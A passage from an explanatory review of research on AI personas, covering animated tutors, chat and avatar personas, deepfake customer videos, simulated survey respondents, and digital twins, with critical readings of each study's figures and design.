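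Twenty pupils used each of the five versions of Herman. The most expressive version combined animated explanations with spoken advice. A muted one gave no explanations, but still introduced the problems and congratulated pupils on correct choices. Pupils rated even the muted Herman 4.1 out of 5 for entertainment value, compared with 4.3 for the most expressive version. Lester and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of a lifelike character can make pupils see a program much more positively, and called this the persona effect.

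The experiment can't establish such an effect, because every pupil had a Herman. With no group using the program alone, we can't tell how much of the enthusiasm was for the character and how much was for designing plants. The pupils may also have rated Herman generously. Those with the muted Herman rated the usefulness of his advice 4.5, the same as those with the most expressive one, although the muted Herman had given hardly any advice. Later reviews of animated tutors found a weaker effect that depended on the task.

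Pupils' test scores rose most with the three versions of Herman that explained general principles. They rose less with the muted version and the one that only told pupils which parts to choose, so a character could evidently be entertaining without teaching as much.

### From a profile page to a chat

Product designers use "persona" for an invented customer who represents a group of real ones. They usually present this customer on a page with a name, a photograph and some facts. In *When Personas Talk to You*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) compared such a page with a chat. Their 54 participants were mostly computer science researchers and engineers. A program had built two personas, Linda and Mark, from about 10,000 Americans' answers to a survey on artificial intelligence. Each participant used one persona as a page and the other as a chat to answer seven questions, such as how the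 persona felt about driverless vehicles.

These are some of the average ratings, out of 7:

| Rating | Chat | Profile page |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the system | 5.91 | 4.86 |
| Completeness | 4.93 | 5.32 |
| Transparency | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| Credibility | 4.90 | 5.34 |
| Empathy | 3.82 | 4.15 |

The differences in credibility and empathy could easily be due to chance. The difference in completeness was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for factors such as age and experience with chatbots. The evidence that the chat was more usable is much stronger.

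*The 'fourth wall' and other usability issues in AI-generated personas* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from what is evidently the same experiment, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Participants enjoyed the chat more and were at least as confident in their answers, but they got fewer of the seven right. That combination is worrying for anyone who uses such a persona to learn about customers.

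The chat also often failed to act as a character. When a participant asked about using AI to decide who gets medical treatment, it began its answer with "The persona's response to the survey question" and then quoted percentages. Some participants felt they were talking to someone describing Linda, and one complained that there was "no soul". The researchers call this the fourth wall effect and trace it to a prompt that did not ask for first-person answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how believable a chat would be if it stayed in character.

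### Text, voice and an older self

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and a moving avatar by having people talk to a simulated version of themselves 30 years older. The 92 participants, all in the United States, wrote about their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph. A program aged the photograph, and Claude 4 wrote memories for the older self. For someone who hoped to teach biology, it might invent a memory of helping a struggling student pass.

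The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to each of four groups, and each person talked to the agent for about seven to ten minutes:

- text: typed replies, with the aged portrait on the screen
- voice: a clone of the participant's own voice, with the same still portrait
- avatar: the cloned voice, with the portrait moving its face and lips
- control: a neutral artificial voice, with a neutral still face

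Participants rated text the most realistic, at 5.71, with voice at 5.55, the avatar at 5.41 and the control at 4.60. After the conversation, the avatar group could picture their future selves most vividly, with an adjusted score 1.08 points above the control group's, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. None of the differences among text, voice and avatar was statistically significant, and the four groups did not differ significantly in engagement, trust or how persuasive they found the agent.

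Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling the conversation feels matters more than its form. They may be right, but with 23 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the three media work equally well. It would probably have missed a half-point difference in realism. The text group also saw a face, so the results don't cover chats without a picture.

The evidence that a compelling conversation matters is correlational. For example, people who found the agent more persuasive also tended to report a larger increase in connection with their future selves (a correlation of 0.39). People who simply enjoyed the session might have given high ratings on both.

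The medium may have affected what people discussed. Reflections on life and the future made up 19% of messages in the text group, 26% in the voice group and 31% in the avatar group. About 53% of the text group's messages were about careers and business. These percentages count messages, so a few talkative people could have influenced them.

A single conversation also can't show whether a voice keeps its appeal. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared text with two kinds of voice. The medium had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised with others. Albrecht and colleagues, apparently describing the same trial, report that voice had early benefits that faded with longer use. Neither result measures believability, but both are reasons to doubt that a voice will hold people's interest indefinitely.

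Giving a persona a pleasant voice doesn't correct faults in what it says. In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025), designers who interviewed a persona by voice found it natural and useful, but persistently too positive when they wanted criticism. That fault came from the language model.

### People who talk to a face

In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025) had 80 people in the UK complete a questionnaire about either personality or everyday lapses of memory and attention. Half answered an agent's follow-up questions by typing to a chatbot, and the other half by speaking to a lifelike video avatar that used the same language model.

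Spoken answers to the avatar averaged 29 words, about twice the 14-word average for typed answers. Krajcovic and colleagues see this as evidence that an agent with a body increases engagement, but people often use more words when they speak than when they type. The longer answers did not take more time: the avatar group spent 15 seconds on a typical answer and the text group 22. The study did not include a comparison group that spoke to a voice without a face.

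People rated the avatar lower than the chatbot for naturalness (3.67 compared with 3.90 out of 5) and for their experience with it (4.12 compared with 4.40), but neither difference was significant. Of the 40 people who used the chatbot, 35 wanted to keep typing, while 13 of the 40 who used the avatar wanted to keep talking and 18 would have preferred to type. The agent was an interviewer without a life story, so the study is better evidence about engagement than about whether people would believe in a character.

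*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice alone with a virtual human, which comes closer to separating the effect of the face from that of the voice. The voice averaged 7.5 out of 10 for trust and 8.15 for perceived effectiveness, while the virtual human averaged 7.05 and 7.2. Individual ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points, so these differences are only weak evidence that adding a body lowered the ratings.

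### Deepfake customers

A larger difference appeared in *The realness of fakes* (2023), in which Kaate, Salminen and colleagues turned invented customers into deepfake videos. Each of the 90 participants met three personas, one in a video of an artificial presenter talking about the persona's habits and needs, one on an illustrated profile page, and one in plain text. The researchers varied which persona appeared in which medium. After each persona, participants designed an app or game to help that person shop in a greener way.

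| Rating (out of 7) | Video | Profile page | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.53 | 5.60 | 5.59 |
| Empathy | 3.11 | 4.31 | 4.27 |
| Immersion | 4.06 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| Willingness to use | 3.88 | 4.90 | 4.95 |
| Uncanniness | 4.74 | 2.13 | 2.36 |

The video did significantly worse on all of these measures, by about two points for credibility but less than half a point for immersion. The profile page and the plain text hardly differed, so a still photograph with bullet points seems to have added little. The medium made no significant difference to how long people spent on the design task. A minority of sixteen participants scored the video higher overall than either alternative.

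Besides a moving face, the video had a voice, and people could not skim it as they could a page. They rated it 3.96 for sense of control, compared with more than 5.7 for the other two versions, which might explain some of their reluctance to use it. Testing an audio recording of the same script would have shown how much the face contributed to the video's poorer results.

The researchers made the videos with an early version of this technology, and some viewers noticed twitching necks, unreal hair and odd blinking. Newer faces should be better, but one participant still complained of "weird nodding" in the avatars that Krajcovic and colleagues chose in late 2024 because they looked more natural than the competition. Another said the conversation felt fairly natural when they weren't looking at the screen.

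### A sense of company

The usual argument for adding a voice or face is that social cues make people feel that someone is there. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that people tend to treat agents more like people when the agents have bodies, and that users in earlier studies generally had a worse experience with agents that had no visible form. *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulated patients, whose tone and expressions might draw more genuine empathy from trainee therapists.

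Humanlike agents can also make people more guarded. According to *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026), avatars may make an agent seem more empathetic and believable, but they can make people more deferential and more concerned about how they come across. Krajcovic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which humanlike agents encouraged students to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information. Patients might therefore find a simulated doctor more believable if it has a face, but tell it less about their drinking.

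The experiments offer only modest support for the idea that a face increases engagement. The long spoken answers in *Talking Surveys* are consistent with it, but speech alone could explain them. In *Future You*, engagement did not differ significantly between the groups.

### More channels, more mistakes

Every added channel gives a character another way to go wrong. A model playing Darwin in text can only get the words wrong. If it has a voice, it can also have the wrong accent or wait too long before answering, and if it has an animated face, it can blink at the wrong moment. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that people feel uncomfortable when an agent looks more human than its abilities justify.

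Participants' comments fit this explanation. Several people who spoke to the survey avatar complained of long pauses, and one found it robotic because it mostly repeated what they said. A participant who watched the deepfake James objected that he wasn't Irish, presumably because his voice or appearance didn't match his description. The same person was too distracted by his moving ears to follow what he said. None of these experiments deliberately varied how well the channels matched, so the comments support the explanation but don't prove it.

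One channel can also make up for the faults of another. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar in a hospital uniform with 156 participants, who watched videos because there were too many of them for live conversations. The uniform contributed least to trust, and the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most, possibly because the sound was not always clear.

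### Almost human

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots look more human, but only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human, its remaining flaws make it eerie, and people like it again only when it becomes fully convincing. This dip is called the uncanny valley. A photorealistic Darwin might seem eerie in this way, which was not a risk for a cartoon character like Herman the Bug.

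The deepfake ratings match what this theory predicts. Kaate and colleagues also cite an earlier test of six picture styles for personas. More realistic pictures generally made a persona seem more credible, but realistic cartoons lowered people's ratings. The effect may be stronger when people see their own face. Albrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found talking copies of themselves more uncanny than copies of strangers. This might be why the researchers' avatar did not seem more realistic than plain text.

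The uncanny valley is a less certain explanation for why people doubted the deepfakes. Participants who found a video more uncanny also found it less credible, with a correlation of −0.81. But the correlation was almost as strong, at −0.76, for the plain text versions, which had no face. The questions about uncanniness may have measured a general feeling that the persona was fake.

Another experiment that Kaate and colleagues describe suggests that artificial faces are disturbing when their parts don't fit together. It used a war documentary in which software had disguised the faces of torture victims. Viewers found it more unsettling when the software replaced only the eyes than when it replaced the whole face, and they found the fully replaced faces less uncanny than the real ones.

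To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change a character's face while keeping its words and voice the same. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes software that could help by adding a 2D or 3D avatar to an existing voice service. With a tool like this, a museum could give the same spoken answers to a cartoon Darwin, a lifelike Darwin and a Darwin with no face.

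## Whether group personas express the group's views

In any medium, a character's opinions come from the language model behind it. This matters far more when a political party or a company polls a thousand simulated voters or customers than when a museum guide entertains visitors, because the party or company may act on the answers. Researchers can only test how faithfully such a group represents real people by comparing its answers with theirs.

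### Voters rebuilt from a survey

The best-known early test, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), had encouraging results. It used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers turned real participants' answers to American surveys into short first-person backstories, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." GPT-3 then continued each backstory, and the researchers called the simulated participants a "silicon sample".

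GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers are not a representative sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of backstories from a representative survey and used GPT-3 only to estimate how someone with each backstory would vote:

vote share = sum over all backstories of (share of people with that backstory × GPT-3's probability of that vote)

This corrects for having too many people of one kind, but it only works if GPT-3's probabilities are right for each kind.

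In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The second study compared GPT-3's votes with those that participants in the American National Election Studies had reported:

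| Election | Republican share in the survey | Republican share from GPT-3 | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

The 2020 result is impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included each person's party and political ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans. Among independents, it matched only 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections, where a coin toss would match about half. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. Errors of four to six points would also be too large to forecast a close election.

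The third study tested relations between answers. For 12 questions from the 2016 survey, GPT-3 predicted each answer from the same person's other 11. The strength of association between pairs of answers, measured from 0 to 1, differed from that in the real data by only 0.026 on average. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) emphasises that GPT-3 had all of a person's other answers to work from. Filling one gap in a real questionnaire is much easier than inventing a respondent. In the same paper, a classifier could distinguish census data generated by language models from real data with very high accuracy.

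### Pew's questions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their test, OpinionQA, uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls on topics from guns to privacy. They recorded the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to the answer options. They then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far these probabilities were from the distribution of answers given by the American public and by 60 groups within it.

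Without a persona, every model's opinions were further from those of the general public than any of the 60 groups' opinions were. For most models, the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models without post-training came closest to the opinions of people with moderate views and low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. All the models were a poor match for people over 65 and widowed people.

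The researchers then gave the models personas from 22 groups and asked them 500 contentious questions. They tried three ways of telling a model which group to play and, for each question, kept whichever worked best. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model had matched worst before were still matched less well than the others.

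One post-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single answer a probability above 0.99, and its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates much more than the range of views within those groups, which Santurkar and colleagues call close to a caricature.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each person, including party, and asked it to choose between two candidates. Santurkar and colleagues usually gave one fact and scored the full distribution of answers to questions that may have little to do with that fact. A model could easily do well on the first test and badly on the second.

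### Averages, distributions and relations

Suppose 50 tenants and 50 homeowners rate a proposed rent cap from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Among the tenants, 30 answer 5, 10 answer 3 and 10 answer 1. Among the homeowners, 10 answer 5, 10 answer 3 and 30 answer 1. The tenants' average is 3.8, the homeowners' is 2.2, and the overall average is 3.0.

Here are three ways of simulating these people:

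| | Overall average | Answers | Gap between tenants and owners | Variation that housing explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.0 | 40 ones, 20 threes, 40 fives | 1.6 | 20% |
| Everyone neutral | 3.0 | 100 threes | 0 | No variation |
| Shuffled answers | 3.0 | 40 ones, 20 threes, 40 fives | 0 | 0% |
| Typical answers | 3.0 | 40 twos, 20 threes, 40 fours | 1.6 | 80% |

All three simulations match the average. The shuffled simulation also matches the distribution, but its tenants and owners have the same opinions, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know who supports the cap. In the typical simulation, 40 tenants answer 4, 40 owners answer 2 and everyone else answers 3. It reproduces the gap between the groups exactly, but nobody holds a strong view, and the tenants who oppose the cap are missing.

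The last column shows that the typical simulation also exaggerates how much people's opinions depend on whether they rent or own. The variance of the real answers (their average squared distance from the mean of 3.0) is 3.2. If every tenant answered 3.8 and every owner 2.2, the variance would be 0.64, so housing explains 0.64 / 3.2, or 20%, of the real variation. In the typical simulation, it explains 0.64 / 0.8, or 80%.

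Recent models make much the same error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built personas from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the models' answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the participants' own. The details in the persona explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models also exaggerated the differences between kinds of people, which simulations typically do not.

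The models' answers correlated more strongly than real people's answers with the estimated average for someone with the same profile (0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44). This helps explain why simulated surveys can look accurate. The models partly capture what is typical of each profile, which averages and broad group differences depend on, but they miss most of what makes people with the same profile disagree.

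Asking the same persona again doesn't reproduce the disagreement among real people who share its details. Answers varied across repeated runs only 12% as much as real people's answers varied after accounting for those details. The models also relied heavily on a few details, especially personal values. When the researchers withheld the most influential detail for each of the 15 questions, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of them.

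### Speaking as an outsider would

A model's picture of what is typical might also be wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that models tend to describe a group the way outsiders do. Most text online doesn't state its author's race, gender or disability, and when a text does mention "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted. A model given this label therefore draws on text about blind people at least as much as text by them.

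They call this misportrayal, and distinguish it from flattening, the loss of variety within a group. They attribute flattening to training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text and so favours common answers over unusual ones.

To test both claims, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders speaking about the group or imitating it. They then told four models to answer the same questions in free text from the perspective of someone with that identity, and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

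Six measures of similarity across the four models gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what it is like to belong to it. The models were significantly closer to outsiders than to group members in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group, and the models were closer to outsiders in 32 for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

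These counts are less decisive than they look, because the six measures compare the same answers and so tend to agree. Part of the resemblance may also come from the task. Anyone asked to speak as a person with impaired vision is likely to mention eyesight, whereas someone who has impaired vision may see no reason to mention it when discussing immigration. GPT-4 did, describing "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Whatever the cause, this answer is a poor guide to what people with impaired vision think about immigration.

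The evidence for flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a scale. Models playing nonbinary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if all nonbinary people used "they", though one real participant used both "he" and "they".

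Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though it helped less for White people. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, but GPT-4 started to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

They expect both problems to persist in newer models trained to predict online text, but make no claim about models trained in other ways. The four models are from 2023, so the exact counts may be outdated. The lack of variety that Suchecki and Florès found in 2026 suggests that at least the flattening persists.

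### More information about the people

Developers might get better results by giving a model more than a group label. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* tested this with a long-running panel of Dutch households. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played 500 people in each of two tasks. Some personas contained only 34 background facts, such as age and income. Others added a summary of the person's answers from before 2023, and some of these also included the earlier answers most relevant to each question. The models predicted the same people's later answers.

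Richer personas matched the distribution of answers better. For the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4's average distance from the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.53 with no persona to 0.38 with background facts and 0.31 with relevant earlier answers. Part of the improvement from background facts may have come simply from varying the prompt. Without a persona, the model received the same prompt 500 times, so there was little to make its answers vary. Giving each persona someone else's background would have shown how much of the gain came from variety alone.

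The relations between answers hardly improved. The researchers sorted the real and simulated people separately into types based on their answers, then compared the two groupings on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the regular questions, eleven of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored between 0 and 0.01, and the other scored 0.13. A company that used such personas to divide its customers into types would therefore probably find the wrong types.

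Personas came closest to the distribution of real people's answers on family, politics, values and religion, and did worse on leisure, personality and social life. They predicted answers less accurately when opinions varied more, which is when a survey is most needed. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups.

Most organisations that want to simulate a survey don't have years of answers from the people concerned. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether other kinds of data could be used instead. They had a model write personas from eight sources: film reviews, shopping histories, five sets of survey data and the model's own general knowledge. They then simulated each of the five surveys using personas from the other sources, mainly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thirty agents represented each group. Each agent estimated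 the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

The researchers mainly compared personas from other sources with a prompt that stated a single attribute, such as "You are Male". Their main measure of error was the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. By this measure, the other personas beat the single-attribute prompt in only 5 of 35 comparisons. On the General Social Survey, a large American survey, the single-attribute prompt had an error of 15.1%. Personas drawn from film reviews had an error of 16.9%, the same as a prompt that stated no group.

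One reason is that the model had to infer each reviewer's or shopper's age, sex and politics and often got them wrong, so a persona based on a woman's data could represent men. When the researchers used people's real attributes to assign survey-based personas to groups, the error fell in all 12 cases they could test. These personas then beat the single attribute in six cases, up from one.

Personas did best when they came from the target survey. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from people's real attributes and 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, then tested them on the remaining questions. In three runs, the error was 11.1%, 13.9% and 15.3%, compared with 13.1%, 14.7% and 16.9% for the single attribute. The improvement is about one or two percentage points, and the method requires having already surveyed the population.

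### A Korean speaker or an answer in Korean

Researchers who want views from another culture often tell a model in English that it is a native speaker of that culture's language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared this with asking the model in that language and translating its answer into English. They gave eight models 600 requests for advice about friends, family, partners and colleagues, using 12 languages besides English.

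The native-speaker personas used more friendly and positive words than the translated answers, but paid less attention to the other person's feelings and gave less concrete advice. The models also had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as compromise. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases when asked in English without a persona, 32.3% with a native-speaker persona, and 28.8% in the other language. The persona reduced confrontation by only about a third as much as the change of language did.

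Won and Hu did not collect answers from native speakers, so they can't say whether asking in Korean gives more authentic Korean advice than the other method. The questions also came from an English-language forum, and translation may explain some of the difference, although the main results held when they kept only the best translations. Their study does show that the two methods are not interchangeable.

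### Life stories instead of labels

Another approach replaces the label with an invented life story. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes a platform for running surveys this way. A language model without post-training answers open-ended interview questions about its life, making up a person with a childhood, a job and values. A language model then reads the story and answers multiple-choice questions about the person's age, income and so on. Researchers can use these answers to pick a set of stories whose characters resemble the population they want to study.

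*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced the method with about 10,000 stories and tested it on three Pew surveys. In the best cases, prompts using the stories matched the distribution of real answers 18% better than other prompts did and improved a measure of consistency by 27%.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, applied it to decisions about money. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. In the trust game, the amount a player sends is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. Americans give more to supporters of their own party, and in four experiments the researchers compared the size of this preference in real and simulated players.

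Averaged over Democrats and Republicans in all four experiments, models with demographic prompts missed the real preference by $0.41 to $0.64, depending on the model and the wording, while models with life stories missed it by $0.12 to $0.22. In one dictator game, real Republicans gave their own side $2.33 more. Mixtral 8x22B gave $1.65 to $1.87 more with demographic prompts and $2.37 more with life stories. This is good evidence that the stories can reproduce a relation between party and behaviour, though only for one well-studied relation in one country.

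Extra detail can also make a simulation worse. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), adding more model-written detail to personas moved a simulated US election steadily to the left, until every state voted Democratic. Moon and colleagues blame post-training, which they say makes models write about pleasant, successful people and leave out hardship and unattractive traits. They found that models were considerably worse at predicting what people write on Reddit after post-training than before it. This makes their explanation plausible, but testing it directly would require both kinds of model to write and play the same people.

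### What the defenders claim

Few defenders of these methods say simulated groups can replace real ones. Argyle and colleagues suggested using simulated groups to try out question wordings, choose which variables to measure and find relations worth studying before recruiting anyone. Their study of words used to describe the two parties cost $29 to run on GPT-3. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that models can simulate what various people might say, but that researchers must confirm the results with human data. Wang and colleagues accept that simulated participants may be justified in pilot studies, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

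Defenders can also point to tasks that don't require models to reproduce the distribution of people's answers. Someone choosing which of ten shampoos to test first, for example, needs to know their likely order of popularity but not exactly how many people would buy each. Suchecki and Florès cite research on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which models ranked products by how likely people were to buy them. The models' rankings agreed with people's about 90% as well as two surveys of people would be expected to agree with each other. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

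Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that each purpose needs a different kind of accuracy. A pilot study may only need the direction of an effect, which the models usually got right in their Lithuanian data. Planning how many people to recruit also requires realistic variation. By the usual formula, the number needed to detect a given gap is proportional to the variance within each group. In the rent example, that variance is 2.56 for real people and 0.16 for the typical simulation, so a researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit a sixteenth of the people needed.

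Using simulated employees to look for new relations is also risky. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects (where one variable influences another through a third) that were absent from the real data, and four appeared in the models' answers. A researcher who took these four as hypotheses could waste a real study on each.

Piloting a questionnaire is probably the safest use of simulated respondents. They can reveal a missing answer option or a question that nearly everyone would answer the same way. They are less suitable, though, for comparing two wordings because, as Lin notes, models can react strongly to small changes that people would ignore. The pilot might therefore show a difference between the wordings that would not appear with human respondents.

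Simpler methods can match language models at simulating survey answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a standard statistical model to the answers of other employees and used it to generate artificial answers. These scored 0.82 for similarity to the real data, while the best of 37 language models scored 0.81. Researchers who already have survey data may therefore gain little from simulated respondents. Language models have the advantage of being able to answer questions nobody has asked yet, but there are no human answers to check those responses against.

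## Whether a persona of one person expresses that person's views

A simulation can match tenants' opinions about a rent cap as a group and still get individual tenants wrong. Suppose Joan is one of the ten tenants who strongly oppose the cap. If the simulation makes her a supporter and turns a real supporter into an opponent, the totals stay the same. These errors wouldn't affect a pollster who needs only the totals, but if the agent were Joan's digital twin and spoke for her at a meeting, it would misrepresent her view.

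### Two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a long interview helps a language model answer as a particular person. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on subjects such as race. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could see how consistent each person's responses were over time.

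In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 plays the participants. The table shows how often different methods matched people's own answers to 150 survey questions:

| Source of the answers | Matching answers | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Model with a short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
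| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Normalized accuracy allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

normalized accuracy = share of the person's answers that the agent matches / share that the person matches two weeks later

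If an agent matches 68% of Joan's answers, and Joan matches 80% of her own earlier answers, the agent scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

A person's agreement with their own retest isn't a true upper limit on an agent's accuracy, though. If Joan would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always says yes will match her 90% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be above 1.

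A bigger problem is that the score can make a useless agent look good. Giving every participant the most common answer requires no knowledge of anyone, yet it scores 0.75. It is more informative to ask how far an agent gets from that baseline towards the participants' own consistency. Demographic facts cover about 5% of the distance, the interview 50%, and the interview with other survey answers 67%:

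(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

That is a large improvement on demographics. To keep the interviews from simply giving the model the answers, the researchers compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. The interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave the model a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A twin can reasonably draw such conclusions, but this makes the results depend on what the interview covered.

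The interview and survey answers did not help the model predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on the retest. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values without revealing how they act when money is involved. Joan's interview might therefore help a model predict her opinion of a rent cap but not how much she would give to a tenants' legal fund.

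Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Five hundred answers and a correlation of 0.20

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions. Most of the questions concern personality, and others test thinking skills or ask about economic choices. In an earlier test, twins built from this dataset had a normalized accuracy of 0.88.

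Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then played each person, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / length of the scale)

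If Joan answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. This shows whether people who answered higher than others had twins that did the same.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
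| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given more than 500 answers per person were hardly more accurate than a model given no personal information. The correlation improved to 0.20, but that is still weak and means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people.

On average, the twins' answers were closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some errors had a consistent direction. The twins answered factual questions more accurately than the people they represented, and their answers were more favorable to software that screens job applicants, so the twin of someone who distrusts such software might well give answers that favor it.

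Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation they found was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with a setting that makes its answers less random.

### Accurate twins that tell nobody apart

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can be accurate without distinguishing between people. Suppose eight out of ten people answer yes to a question. If all their twins say yes, the twins are right 80% of the time, but they don't show which two people said no. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the twins also have a perfect normalized accuracy of 1.

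Another set of twins might correctly predict no for those two people, but also predict no for two who said yes. These twins are also right 80% of the time, but their correlation with the real answers is 0.61.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people how little control they felt they had. The twins' accuracy was 0.89 with demographic facts and 0.91 with all the earlier answers, while the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56. The researchers explain this with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. The twins are each one point off whether they both answer 3 or answer 3 and 5, but in the second case the higher answer correctly identifies the person who feels less in control.

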